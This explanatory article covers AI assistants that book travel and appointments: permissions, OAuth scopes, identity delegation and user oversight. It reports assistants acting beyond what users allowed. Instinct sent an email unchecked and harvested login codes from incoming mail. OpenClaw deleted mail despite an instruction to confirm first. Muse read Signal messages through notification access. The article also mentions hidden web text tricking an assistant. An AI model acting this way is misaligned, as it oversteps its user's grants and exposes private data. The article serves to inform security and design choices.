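# AI assistants that schedule appointments and book travel: permissions, identity, security and user oversight

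## What these platforms are and how a request becomes a booking

A continuously running AI assistant acts for a person through that person's own accounts. It reads their mail and calendar, opens web pages, fills in forms and, in some versions, makes payments. Companies and journalists mostly call such a system an "agent". The platform is the software and servers that run the assistant, maintain its connections to outside accounts and enforce limits on what it does. Meta's Muse, Google's Gemini Spark and OpenAI's dots are platforms that a company runs for its customers, while OpenClaw is free software that people install on their own machines. Meetings and trips feature heavily in the advertising. Meta lists booking travel as an example of what Muse can do, and OpenAI pitches dots for scheduling meetings and arranging travel, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new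 AI personal agent*.

A chatbot produces text in a conversation and leaves the user to act on it. Shivam's *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark* distinguishes assistants from chatbots by their ability to work directly with outside services. A scheduling page that shows visitors the free half-hours in someone's diary also acts, but it follows rules its programmer fixed in advance, and those rules don't connect a meeting in Lisbon with a flight the evening before. An assistant that runs inside a browser session can make that connection and fill in the airline's form, but it stops working when the session ends. If the airline moves the flight a week later, the traveller has to notice. Newer products keep working between sessions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots* explains that a dot continues in the background when ChatGPT is closed.

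Attempts to build assistants like these go back at least to 2003, when the US defence research agency DARPA began funding CALO. In that project, the research institute SRI International and its partners tried to build software that would learn an office worker's habits and organise their mail and meetings. Siri grew out of SRI's work, and Apple bought it in 2010. Language models that could operate ordinary web pages revived the idea. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which clicked through websites in a remote browser. That July it released a version that could use a whole computer, announced in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), a post that OpenAI now labels outdated. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the software that became OpenClaw in November 2025, under the name Warelay, and settled on the present name at the end of January 2026. Meta launched Muse in September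 2026, and OpenAI launched dots on 29 September.

### The parts of a platform

These assistants are built around a language model, which takes in text and returns text. The model cannot open a mailbox or calendar directly, but it can return a structured request, such as one to search a calendar between two dates. A program called the harness then runs the tool that carries out the request. The harness also passes information to the model and keeps the state of the work.

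*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) surveys open-source assistants of the OpenClaw type and describes the cycle they share. The harness waits for an event, such as a message from the user. It then gives the model the new message, the recent conversation, relevant stored facts about the user and descriptions of the available tools. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the list of messages and calls the model again. The cycle stops when the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches a maximum number of rounds, and the user then gets a reply.

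An assistant can reach outside services through a connector or a browser. A connector links it to an account, such as a mailbox or calendar, through an interface that the service built for programs. Where no connector exists, the assistant uses a browser to navigate the same web pages that people use. Airlines differ on which of these methods they allow, if any. Southwest built a plugin for booking flights from ChatGPT, while United is restricting bookings by assistants, as Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* reports. A connector can separate permission to read from permission to send, but an assistant using a logged-in browser session can click anything the customer could.

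Persistent memory is information about the user and past work that the platform stores and gives back to the model in later sessions. A timer starts background work without anyone sending a message. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* reports that tasks in a related OpenAI product can run once, repeat on a schedule, start when an event occurs, or monitor something for changes.

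The remaining parts limit what the assistant can do. A credential is a secret that proves a right of access, such as a password or card number. The credential store keeps these secrets, ideally where the model cannot read them. An outgoing gate, which is separate from the model, checks whatever the assistant tries to send out and allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. Muse has one, which Meta calls Sentinel. An approval request pauses the work and shows the user a specific action to allow or refuse. OpenAI's help page *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* tells users to check the app, the account and the proposed action before they approve, and warns that the platform may deny a sensitive action outright instead of requesting approval.

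Written instructions, such as telling the model to be careful, steer its output but don't enforce anything, and text that arrives later can override them. A limit that must hold therefore has to be set in a part of the system that the model's output cannot rewrite. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user of a computer, and the harness to the operating system's kernel, the core program through which every access has to pass.

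### One trip, step by step

Maya, who is fictional, lives in London and has to meet Jonas and Priya in Lisbon during the week of 8 March. She asks her assistant to find a day that suits all three and to book a return flight and two hotel nights for under £600 in total. Jonas works at Maya's firm and lets colleagues see when he is busy. Priya works elsewhere, so the assistant has to write to her.

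Maya's message starts the first cycle. The model requests her calendar and Jonas's, which show that they are both free on Wednesday and Thursday. The assistant drafts an email offering those two days, Maya approves it, and the harness sends it through the mail connector. The cycle ends there because nothing more can happen until Priya answers.

Priya's reply the next morning starts a new cycle. The model retains nothing from the day before, so the budget, the two days on offer and the reason for writing to Priya must come from the saved conversation or persistent memory. The platform therefore handles Maya's single errand as a series of short runs linked by stored text. The £600 limit carries over only if the harness passes it to each new run.

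Priya picks Wednesday. The assistant finds flights out on Tuesday and back on Thursday for £230, and a room at £155 a night, for a total of £540 with two nights' stay. It holds the fare, asks Maya to approve both payments, and then pays. It collects the booking references from her inbox, tells the others the time and place, and sets the timer to check for changes until she is home.

| Step | What the platform reads | What it sends out | What nobody can take back |
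|---|---|---|---|
| Reading calendars | Maya's entries for the week; Jonas's busy hours | Queries to the calendar service; the entries, to whoever runs the model | The model provider's receipt of those entries |
| Proposing times | Addresses and earlier mail with Priya | An email that offers Wednesday and Thursday | The email, and what it tells Priya about Maya's week |
| Searching | Priya's reply; fares and room prices | Route, dates, number of travellers | Very little: a search creates no obligation |
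| Holding | Terms and expiry time of the hold | Maya's name and contact details | Any fee for the hold |
| Paying | Final price and cancellation terms | Traveller details and a means of payment | Whatever the fare and room terms make non-refundable |
| Confirming | Booking references in Maya's inbox | Calendar entries; a message to Jonas and Priya | The message, and any travel the others book because of it |
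| Watching for changes | Airline mail, flight times, the calendar | An alert to Maya if something moves | Nothing, until a change leads to a new booking |

Holding matters because Maya's budget covers two purchases from two sellers. Suppose the assistant pays £230 for a non-refundable fare, then the £310 hotel sells out and the next one costs £390. The trip now costs £620, and Maya can't recover the fare by turning down the more expensive room. The assistant can mostly avoid this problem if the airline will hold the fare while it checks the room. Not every airline will. In that case, the best available order is to check the room first, then pay for whichever booking Maya can still cancel, and accept some risk on the other.

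Meta says Muse checks with the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase. On this trip, it would check with Maya four times: before emailing the proposed times, booking the flight, booking the hotel, and sending the message that confirms the meeting. She would still make fewer decisions than if she arranged everything by hand, though these four are the ones with consequences.

Only a persistent assistant can do the watching step, and how much it can do depends on what the platform allows in the background. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*, a dot with no assigned task does research through connected apps in a read-only mode, so it cannot send messages, change anything in an app or control the browser. It could find the airline's email about a new departure time, but rebooking would have to wait for Maya.

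### Where the assistant runs, and who can step in

OpenClaw runs on a computer that its user controls. It saves conversations and memory files there, so Maya could open them in a text editor, and she could stop the assistant by switching the machine off. However, it usually calls a model run by an outside company, such as Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models. Although the saved files stay on Maya's machine, each cycle then sends that company the text the harness has assembled, including calendar entries.

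It also leaves the user to control the assistant without help. The OpenClaw Foundation publishes the software but does not operate anyone's copy, so Maya could not ask a support desk to freeze her assistant if it began booking the wrong week. Pirch and colleagues tested four assistants of this type and concluded that running them securely takes careful configuration and detailed knowledge of the system, which most people who want help booking a trip presumably lack.

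The vendor of a hosted product holds the working copy of everything. Muse, for example, gives each user a separate virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) in Meta's cloud and keeps the data and credentials for connected services there. The user can disconnect a service or change its access at any time. Meta can alter or halt the whole system, which protects users when something goes wrong but also makes them dependent on Meta. Meta has announced a version for later in 2026 in which only the user holds the encryption key, so Meta could not read the contents. This implies that Meta can read them in the version it launched.

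Gemini Spark runs in Google's cloud and keeps working when the user's device is off, as Shivam notes. It draws on Gmail, Drive and Calendar, so for someone who already keeps their mail with Google, the data stays with the same company but software may use it in new ways. OpenAI's Dots also run on their own cloud computers, separate from the user's laptop unless the user connects the two. The user can set rules for which actions a Dot takes alone, which need approval and which the platform blocks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026).

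Hosting an assistant can involve other companies. Linq, a messaging provider, sends and receives texts between users and their dots for OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The dot has the same memory and plugins by text as in the app. Instinct, a rival for personal use, also works through messages. The vendor may also have a financial stake in what the assistant buys. Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), which summarises reporting by the newsletter Platformer.

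Apple builds its assistant, Siri, into the phone. The revamped version uses personal context, recognises what is on the screen and carries out actions across apps. Much of what it needs is already on the device, and it is designed to send heavier requests to servers that Apple runs. More parties can intervene than in the other arrangements: the person holding the phone, Apple through the operating system, and the maker of each app, who chooses which actions Siri can use. This arrangement suits short tasks with the user present, but seems a weaker fit for the last row of Maya's table, because any work running on the phone stops when the battery dies.

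### How many people use them

The Indian Express reported that the market-research firm Sensor Tower estimated about 2.8 million downloads of the Muse app in its first two weeks. The app also topped the free charts in the United States and Canada. By May 2026, OpenClaw had passed 360,000 stars, which work much like bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub. These numbers are large for new software, but they measure interest rather than bookings.

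In the week of Halloween 2026, Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries, of which AI assistants placed 500 Uber Eats orders and four rides, according to Engadget's report on the company's earnings call. That is about one transaction in 635,000. The total is consistent with Expansión's *¿Una IA puede pedir un Uber por ti?* (2026), which gives 4,061 million trips and orders for the third quarter, or about 312 million a week. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, acknowledged that adoption is at an early stage, though the company thinks assistants could become a new way to attract customers.

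The two sets of figures cover different populations, since Uber operates in many countries and Muse began its rollout in the United States. Uber's count may also miss some assistant orders, because an assistant that signs in through a browser with the customer's password can look just like the customer. But even if Uber missed 99 of every 100 such orders, assistants would still account for less than 0.02% of the week's business. Most people who installed Muse were evidently not using it to order cars or dinner.

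It is harder to infer whether they use it for trips like Maya's. Booking a ride takes a few taps, so delegating it to an assistant saves almost nothing, while arranging a meeting for three people with a flight and a hotel takes an evening. If assistants catch on in travel, it will probably be for the more complex arrangements, and Uber's orders would be poor evidence of that use.

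## Permissions: what the assistant may read and do

To book Maya's trip, the assistant needs access to two calendars, a mailbox and a means of payment. Each requires a permission, which lets the assistant read certain data or take certain actions, sometimes only for one task or a limited time. Reading a calendar and adding events to it require separate permissions. Permission to spend £600 on this trip before Friday is also different from permission to spend £600 on anything.

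What a user wants, what the user has granted, and what the connection technically allows can all differ. For example, Maya wants the assistant to send Priya one email offering two days, so she grants it access to send mail from her account. The connection then allows the assistant to send any message to any address, though Maya will never notice the difference if the assistant behaves as she expects.

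Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported that the AI assistant Instinct had sent an email from her connected account without checking with her first, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674*. The email was harmless, and she had given the assistant the access it used. But she had not wanted it to send anything she hadn't seen, and she disconnected her mail.

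A company's connection to a user's account may allow more than the company says it will do, and this gap is hard to spot. FreeBusy, a scheduling service, tells customers that Google's consent screen mentions deleting calendar data even though FreeBusy never deletes any. That may well be true, but an intruder who gained FreeBusy's access could still delete the calendar.

Telling an assistant to ask before acting is no substitute for limiting its permissions. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, then watched it delete mail from her inbox (Fortune, 2026).

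### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Security engineers have a long-standing rule, called least privilege, that a program should have only the access its task requires. The rule limits the damage from errors and attacks, including ones nobody foresaw.

The rule is hard to apply to assistants. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) note that a model can use only the tools and data it knows about, so developers tend to expose everything in case a request calls for it. They also note that the data a request needs may become clear only partway through. When Maya sends her message, for example, nobody knows whether the airline will ask for a passport number.

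Broad access also creates the confused deputy problem, in which a program with extensive rights uses them for someone who lacks them. The programmer Norm Hardy gave the standard example in 1988. A compiler on a shared computer had the right to write to the system's billing file. A user without that right named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the bills without checking whose authority it was using.

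Meta's customer-support chatbot made much the same mistake in 2026. It could reset Instagram passwords, and it treated whoever was chatting with it as the account's owner, according to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta's own AI chatbot*. A personal assistant runs a similar risk because it has Maya's permissions while reading text from Priya, the airline and strangers. Least privilege won't prevent the confused deputy problem, but it reduces what anyone can gain by exploiting it.

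### How a grant works

Most connectors to mail and calendars use OAuth, a protocol that lets an outside program use an account without having its password. When Maya connects her Google account, the platform sends her browser to Google with a list of scopes, which are categories of access that Google has defined, such as sending email. Google signs her in and shows a consent screen that describes each scope in ordinary language. If she accepts, Google gives the platform an access token, a long string of characters that the platform attaches to every later request. Google carries out a request only if the token covers it.

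An access token from Google usually expires after about an hour, but the platform normally also receives a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without involving Maya. The assistant can therefore read Priya's reply the next morning, and one click on a consent screen can give months of access.

Maya can revoke the grant in her Google account or on the platform, and Google then stops issuing new tokens. Revocation cuts off future access but doesn't delete what the platform has already copied. Al Bayan's *«إنستينكت».. مساعد شخصي ذكي أم حصان طروادة؟* reports that Claire Vo, an Instinct user, disconnected her Google account at 11 a.m. one day in August 2026 and received a summary of her email at 2 p.m. The assistant told her it had kept earlier messages to search later. According to the AI Incident Database, the last stored email reportedly predated the disconnection, and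 nobody has confirmed any continued access to her Gmail. The revocation therefore probably stopped the assistant from reading new email.

Instinct updated its privacy policy on 17 November. Al Bayan reports that the company now promises to stop using and keeping data it obtained directly from Google Workspace once a user disconnects, unless the law requires otherwise. For other services, disconnecting stops Instinct from collecting new data, but it may keep what it already has until the user separately asks for its deletion. Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?* advises anyone giving up an assistant to wipe its memory as well as disconnect the accounts.

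### What the Google scopes allow

Google advises developers to request the narrowest scope that will do the job. Its Calendar scopes separate seeing availability from seeing the contents of events, and reading from editing. Its Gmail scopes separate sending from reading.

| Scope | What it allows | Use on Maya's trip | What it opens beyond that |
|---|---|---|---|
| calendar.freebusy | Viewing availability | Finding the free days | Busy hours in other weeks |
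| calendar.events.readonly | Viewing events on all calendars | Telling a movable lunch from a fixed appointment | Titles, places and guests of everything else |
| calendar.events.owned | Viewing, creating, changing and deleting events on calendars she owns | Adding the flights and the meeting | Deleting or moving unrelated events |
| calendar | Editing, sharing and permanently deleting every calendar she can access | Nothing extra | Giving outsiders access; deleting whole calendars |
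| gmail.send | Sending email on her behalf | Writing to Priya | Writing to anyone |
| gmail.readonly | Reading her mail | Finding Priya's reply and the booking references | The rest of the mailbox |

Suppose Maya has a hospital appointment on Friday at two. The free/busy scope shows the assistant only that she is busy at that hour. Permission to read events would also reveal which clinic she is attending, both to the assistant and to the company that runs the model. With free/busy access alone, however, the assistant can't distinguish the appointment from a lunch she would happily move. This doesn't matter for this trip, since she and Jonas already have two free days in common. In a fuller week, she might reasonably choose to reveal more.

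Editing brings different risks. An assistant that can change events can delete the wrong one, and changing a meeting may send a notice to everyone invited.

Google classes permission to send mail as "sensitive" and full mailbox access as "restricted", a stricter category. According to EmailEngine's *Gmail API Scopes Reference*, a guide from a maker of email software, read-only access is restricted too. Developers who want a restricted permission must pass a security audit, while those who want only to send mail just need Google to verify their brand. Although a sent email can't be recalled, there is reason to guard reading more closely, because a mailbox contains years of correspondence and receives messages that unlock other accounts.

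Users can choose only from the scopes that a connector's developer decided to request. Cronofy, which sells scheduling software, offers a mode that requests only basic identity details, free/busy times and the list of calendars. CData, which sells data connectors, says that Google has read-only calendar scopes but that its own software offers only the full one. An automation tool described in Okta's *Scopes for Google Calendar connector cards* can create an event only if the customer grants the full calendar scope, which also allows the tool to delete every calendar.

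### The smallest set of grants for Maya's trip

The assistant needs six kinds of access for Maya's errand. For each one, the table lists the narrowest permission that would work and the further limits that would restrict it to this trip.

| Purpose | Narrowest grant | Limits for the platform to add |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a day | Free/busy times | Maya and Jonas only; the week of 8 March; ends once Priya has chosen |
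| Writing to the others | gmail.send | One proposal to Priya and one confirmation to both; Maya approves each |
| Reading replies and references | gmail.readonly | Priya's thread, plus mail from the chosen airline and hotel; ends on Thursday 11 March |
| Recording the trip | Writing to a separate calendar | New entries for this trip only |
| Paying | A card or payment account | One return flight and one two-night stay; £600 for both together; ends once both bookings are complete |
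| Watching for changes | No further grant | Alerts only, with no rebooking; ends on Thursday 11 March |

The idea of a separate calendar comes from a reply in a Google developer forum, *Scope issue Calendar API*. The reply lists scopes that let a program read the user's availability and write to its own calendar without seeing the user's events. With these scopes, the assistant could not read or change Maya's existing entries. But Jonas checks her main calendar, so he might think she was free while she was on a plane.

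The payment limit has to apply to the running total. If the platform applied the £600 limit to each payment separately, the assistant could spend £1,200 in two payments without exceeding it.

Google can't enforce most of the limits in the right-hand column. Gmail has no scope that covers only one correspondent's mail, and Calendar has none that covers only one week. Google offers scopes that let an add-on view messages only while it is running in the mail program. These are closer to permission for a single task, but Maya would have to be at the screen, and the assistant has to wait overnight for Priya. The platform must therefore filter what reaches the model and check what the model sends out, and Maya has to trust it to do both.

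Muse has some of these controls. According to Meta's guide for British users, they can let Muse read email without letting it send any. They must approve purchases, but for other tasks they can let Muse take steps without asking and choose how long that permission lasts. An approval covers only what the user approved.

These settings cover most of Maya's limits on actions and time. The guide mentions no spending cap, but she approves each purchase, so she can keep a running total herself. Muse automatically connects to Facebook, Instagram and Threads if the user's accounts are in the same Accounts Centre, which is more access than Maya needs for a trip to Lisbon.

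### When access to mail becomes access to everything else

Many websites let customers sign in with a short code sent by email. The code shows that whoever is signing in can read the mailbox, which used to be decent evidence that they owned it. An assistant connected to the mailbox can also read the code and use it. Libero's *L'assistente AI Instinct e i rischi strutturali per la privacy degli utenti* reports that in early trials, Instinct took temporary codes from incoming messages on its own initiative to complete sign-ups on outside websites.

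It is hard to say whether the assistant had permission. The user had given it access to mail, which technically allowed it to read the code, and may even have wanted the result. If Maya asks for a flight and the airline emails her a login code, entering the code is arguably part of the job. But the assistant could also read login codes from her pharmacy or her pension provider, where she hasn't asked it to do anything. Password-reset links are riskier, because anyone who can read them can often take over the account. Maya is therefore giving the assistant more power than she would expect from a consent screen that offers permission to read email.

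Meta has Muse ignore one-time codes and password-reset links in connected email, so that permission to read Maya's mail doesn't also give it access to her other accounts. Maya must sometimes enter a code herself as a result, but the protection seems well worth the few seconds that takes.

The rule's strength depends on how Meta enforces it. If the platform removes codes before the text reaches the model, the model can't misuse them. If Meta only instructs the model to disregard them, the rule is no stronger than Yue's request to confirm before acting. The guide's wording fits either design. The guide also mentions only email, while many services send their codes by text message.

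### Signal messages through a notification setting

Soon after Muse's launch, a Meta employee complained internally that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, though she had never knowingly given it access to the app. Signal messages are end-to-end encrypted, which means that only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt them. A colleague replied that Muse's default setup on Android phones included permission to read push notifications, according to a Reuters investigation carried in The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*.

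A phone decrypts a message to display it, and the notification often contains the sender's name and the text. Any app with permission to read notifications can read that text, so Muse didn't need to break the encryption.

Reuters reproduced the access with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies the social effects of AI. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on several operating systems. On an Android phone, it bypassed Meta's own connector tool and took the text from notifications. On an Apple laptop, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility tools for people with disabilities. An iPhone blocked the same requests. Because the testers prompted Muse each time, the tests don't show how often it reads such messages unasked. The evidence on that comes from the employee's complaint and similar internal posts.

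Meta called the problems Reuters raised "isolated incidents" and said Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. Google pointed out that users must deliberately allow an app to read Android notifications. Both answers concern what the user granted, but the employee objected that she had never wanted Muse in her Signal messages.

Meta's answer is also weaker than it sounds, because permission to read notifications covers the whole channel rather than particular data. Someone who grants it so that Muse can spot a gate change also exposes messages from friends, bank alerts and notifications from any apps they install later. Few people would list all of these if asked what they had agreed to. Meta could have requested notifications only from named apps, or treated apps without a connector as off limits.

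Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, wants the operating system to enforce that kind of boundary, and she called for a consistent way for developers to mark their apps as closed to assistants. Apple moved in this direction in the week of the report, when it sharply restricted developers' use of accessibility tools on Macs and introduced permissions designed for assistants. Apple and Google both said they were considering further controls. Android users can prevent Muse from reading Signal messages in notifications by withdrawing its notification access or setting Signal to hide message text there.

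### Letting software predict the answer

An assistant with narrower permissions has to ask for new ones more often. Booking one flight can require a name, a date of birth, a passport number and card details, perhaps stored in different places. Wu and colleagues argue that older permission systems are unsuited to this. Granting permissions at installation requires developers to know in advance what a program will need. Asking at each use works for a phone app that needs the user's location, but an assistant would ask so often that people would tire of answering. The researchers therefore tested whether software could learn a person's choices and make some of them automatically.

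In one study, researchers asked 205 adults in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data in areas such as travel, finance and health. For each question, they could choose to always share the data, share it this time and be asked again, refuse this time and be asked again, or always refuse. In five of the questions, the assistant requested data that the task didn't need, and every question included a warning that this might happen.

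No participant answered correctly for every item, judged against the researchers' list of what each task required. Only 3.0% of participants never shared unnecessary data, and only 8.9% never withheld necessary data. When people wrongly believed an item was necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time. They were more cautious with sensitive documents, withholding passport information in 54.0% of requests, sometimes when the booking required it.

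The prediction system used a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to predict whether a participant would allow or refuse a new request. The model received the participant's earlier decisions, age group, education, gender and attitudes to privacy. It also received the most confident recommendations from a second program, which looked for people with similar histories.

| Decision history given to the system | Requests it answered | Accuracy |
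|---|---|---|
| None | All | 66.9% |
| Decisions from one to four earlier queries | All | 77.7% |
| All available history | All | 85.1% |
| All available history, confident predictions only | 25.9% | 94.4% |

A short history improves accuracy a lot. The score without any history is less impressive than it looks, because participants had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the data, and a program that approved everything would have scored 69.3%. Overall accuracy also does not show the errors that matter most. With all the available history and an answer for every request, the system approved 15.2% of the requests that participants had refused permanently. The stricter threshold raises accuracy to 94.4% but leaves the user to decide almost three-quarters of requests.

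Accuracy also varied with the kind of data. The system was right about whether to share a travel destination 95.5% of the time, but only 59.1% of the time for payment details, mostly because it refused to share them when people would have agreed. It would save Maya questions about sharing her destination, but would help her little with payment.

Such a system may still be worth using, because people who face constant requests may stop reading them, and a careful prediction could be better than an answer given without reading. Wu and colleagues propose automating only the confident predictions, sending the rest to the user and letting the user revoke any decision. Even at the strict threshold, this would remove about a quarter of the interruptions.

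The objection is that predicting a user's usual choice doesn't establish her consent. Maya may have given her passport number to every airline she has flown with, and a program could correctly predict that she would give it to another. But she hasn't agreed to give it to this one, and she might have refused had she noticed that the website belonged to an unfamiliar reseller. The system also repeats users' mistakes because it learns what people tend to allow, which in this study was often more than the task required.

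The study's data strengthens the objection. On average, participants chose "always share" for 33.8% of items and "never share" for 10.7%. For the rest, more than half, they decided for one occasion and asked to be consulted again. The researchers left those answers out when they trained and tested the predictor, so its accuracy applies only to choices people were willing to make permanent. We can't infer from it whether software should answer for someone who wants to be asked. The scenarios were also imaginary and concerned sharing data rather than spending money or sending messages.

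People can consent in advance. If Maya tells the platform to give airlines her name and date of birth whenever they need them to issue a ticket, she has consented to a rule, and the assistant needn't ask each time. An inferred rule is different because she may not know it exists. The assistant could still get most of the benefit of prediction by using predictions to refuse requests or refer them to her, but never to approve anything outside the rules she has set. A mistaken refusal means Maya has to answer an extra question, whereas she can't recover a passport number once the wrong website has it.

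## Identity: in whose name the assistant acts, and which services refuse it

The permissions Maya gave her assistant cover her own accounts, but the hotel hasn't given it any. When the hotel gets a booking request through its website, it has to work out who sent the request, whether Maya authorised it and whether to accept it. How much the hotel can find out depends on how the assistant signs in.

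### Three ways to act for someone

The assistant can log in as Maya, using her password or a browser session she has opened. Security engineers call this impersonation, even when the user has agreed to it. The hotel sees an ordinary customer, so it can't block the assistant without blocking Maya. If the assistant books the wrong week, the hotel's records show that Maya booked it.

With delegation, the assistant presents a token that identifies Maya as the customer and the assistant as the party acting for her. The hotel can cancel that token while Maya keeps using her account, and its records separate what she did from what the assistant did. Those records don't settle who pays for a mistake, but Maya and the hotel can use them to agree on how it happened.

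An assistant can also have its own account, such as an email address from which it writes to Priya. It then doesn't need permission to send mail as Maya, and if the address makes clear whose assistant it is, Priya knows that software wrote to her. This works less well at the hotel, where the assistant's operator would be the customer and Maya would be only the named guest. The hotel would have no evidence that she had authorised the stay, and she might lose any benefits that come with her own account.

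| Method | What the hotel sees | What it can revoke | Whose action its records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging in as Maya | An ordinary customer, perhaps on an unfamiliar device | Maya's session, password or whole account | Maya's |
| Token that identifies both | Maya, and the assistant acting for her | The assistant's token only | The assistant's, on Maya's behalf |
| The assistant's own account | The assistant or its operator | That account | The operator's, with Maya as a guest |

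Maya's Google connection combines these methods. Google can identify which platform holds the token and can revoke it without changing her password. But Priya gets an email from Maya's address and can't tell from it that an assistant was involved.

Impersonation also makes an assistant hard to distinguish from an account thief. When Instinct, the assistant that sent an investor's email without checking with her, logged in to a user's account, the login triggered a security alert because it came from another country. The alert was reasonable, because a cloud-hosted assistant and a criminal who has bought the password both sign in with the correct password, from a data centre, on a machine new to the service.

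A code sent by email may not help, since Instinct has reportedly read such codes. Relaxing the check for logins that look like an assistant's would also help thieves. If the service leaves the check unchanged, users may learn to assume that the assistant triggered every alert, and so dismiss one triggered by a thief.

### Token exchange on Maya's hotel booking

OAuth, the protocol behind Maya's Google connection, has had an extension for delegation since January 2020, called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange. Published as RFC 8693 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, it lets a program exchange one or two tokens for a new one. The standard distinguishes impersonation, where the new token identifies only the user, from delegation, where it also identifies whoever is acting for her.

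Suppose the Lisbon hotel belongs to a chain that supports this. The booking would go as follows:

1. Maya logs in to her account with the chain and allows the platform to make bookings for her. The chain's authorisation server, which issues its tokens, gives the platform a token that represents Maya.
2. The platform already has a token that represents the assistant, which it obtained when it registered with the chain.
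3. Maya approves the room at £155 a night. The platform sends both tokens to the authorisation server, labelling hers the "subject token" and the assistant's the "actor token". It also states which service the new token is for and what the token should allow.
4. The server checks that both tokens are valid and that this assistant may act for Maya. Her token can contain a field, called "may_act", that identifies who is allowed to.
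5. The server returns a new token with Maya as its subject and the assistant in a field called "act", for actor.
6. The platform attaches the new token to the booking request. The booking service checks it and records that the assistant reserved the room for Maya.

The new token might contain these fields:

| Field | Value for this booking | What the hotel learns |
|---|---|---|
| sub | Maya's customer number | Whose booking it is |
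| act | The assistant's identifier | Who is making the request |
| aud | The chain's booking service | Where the token is valid |
| scope | Create a booking | What the token allows |
| exp | Ten minutes after issue | When the token stops working |

The actor token is optional in the standard. If the platform sends only Maya's token, the new token will typically identify only her, and the hotel will again see an ordinary customer. A company can therefore support token exchange and still use impersonation.

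The actor field can also list earlier actors. If Maya's assistant passes the hotel search to a specialist travel assistant, the next token can identify the specialist as the current actor, with Maya's assistant nested inside as an earlier one. Under the standard, services should decide access using only the token's main fields and the current actor. The list of earlier actors would help someone trace how a bad booking happened, but the hotel shouldn't use it to decide whether to accept a booking.

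A token like this still contains little information about what Maya wants. Permission to "create a booking" covers a fortnight in the best suite as well as two nights at £155. A later OAuth extension, RFC 9396, lets a platform specify details such as dates and a maximum amount when it requests authority, if the hotel's systems can process them. Even then, the token can only limit what the assistant does, not show that the assistant chose the right hotel.

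### How a website can recognise an assistant

Many hotels will have a website but no such arrangement with Maya's platform. Programs that visit websites have traditionally identified themselves with a user-agent string, a line of text in each request that names the browser or other software. Any program can put any name there, so the string is useful only for recognising honest visitors.

Signed web requests are harder to fake. Under Web Bot Auth, a scheme that an IETF working group took up in 2025, the platform's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key secret, and publishes the public key in a directory on its own web domain. Whenever the assistant requests a page, the platform uses the private key to sign parts of the request, including the website's name and the signature's expiry time. The request also includes the directory's address, so the website can fetch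 the public key and check the signature. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone with the private key and that nobody has since altered the signed parts.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature for shopping. Visa approves the assistants that take part, and merchants can look up their keys. Each signature applies to a specific page on a merchant's site and indicates whether the assistant is browsing or paying. It includes a value that works only once, so a thief who copies the request can't reuse it. The assistant can also pass on information that helps the merchant recognise the customer.

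Neither scheme's signature proves that the user wanted the action. If hidden text on a web page tricked Maya's assistant into booking five nights, or the model misread the dates, the platform would sign the request just as it signs a correct one. The basic Web Bot Auth signature doesn't identify Maya, and it doesn't have to cover what the assistant typed into the booking form. To know that she wanted this room at this price, the hotel needs evidence of her approval, such as a payment mandate, a signed record of what a user authorised an assistant to buy. A valid signature doesn't make the operator trustworthy either, since a fraudster can create keys too, so a website still has to decide whose signatures it will accept.

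Token exchange is a finished standard, but there is less agreement on how assistants should use it. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a common standard for signing in to websites, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in October 2025. The paper found existing methods adequate for an assistant that works within one organisation, but weaker when the assistant deals with several organisations, works while the user is away or hands tasks to other assistants. Maya's errand mostly falls among these harder cases because it involves an airline, a hotel and an overnight wait. The paper favours delegation over impersonation, so that services can tell the assistant from its user.

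In February 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, published a concept paper for comment, proposing a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing standards to identity and authorisation for AI agents. The paper's examples come mostly from workplaces, and it sets no requirements for a hotel that gets a booking from a stranger's assistant. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, also has a working group on agents. A passkey lets people sign in by unlocking their device, usually with a fingerprint or face scan. An assistant working overnight can't do that for Maya, so she needs a way to give it authority in advance that a website can verify.

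These standards help a service recognise an assistant, but they don't require the service to accept it. They also make assistants easier to refuse, which gives their makers a reason not to identify them.

### United's ban

On 11 November 2026, United Airlines announced that it would bar unauthorised outside assistants from booking its flights. Its website terms now require automated agents to get written permission before using its site or app, according to Travel Noire. The airline also changed its contract of carriage, its agreement with passengers, to prohibit AI agents from making, changing or servicing tickets and from buying related products.

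United's ban applies even when a person supervises the assistant. The contract's definition includes software that acts semi-independently while a person monitors or approves each step, according to news.at's *United Airlines verbietet Buchungen durch KI-Agenten und droht mit Stornierung*. If Maya were flying with United, approving the payment would not be enough, and she would have to complete the purchase herself.

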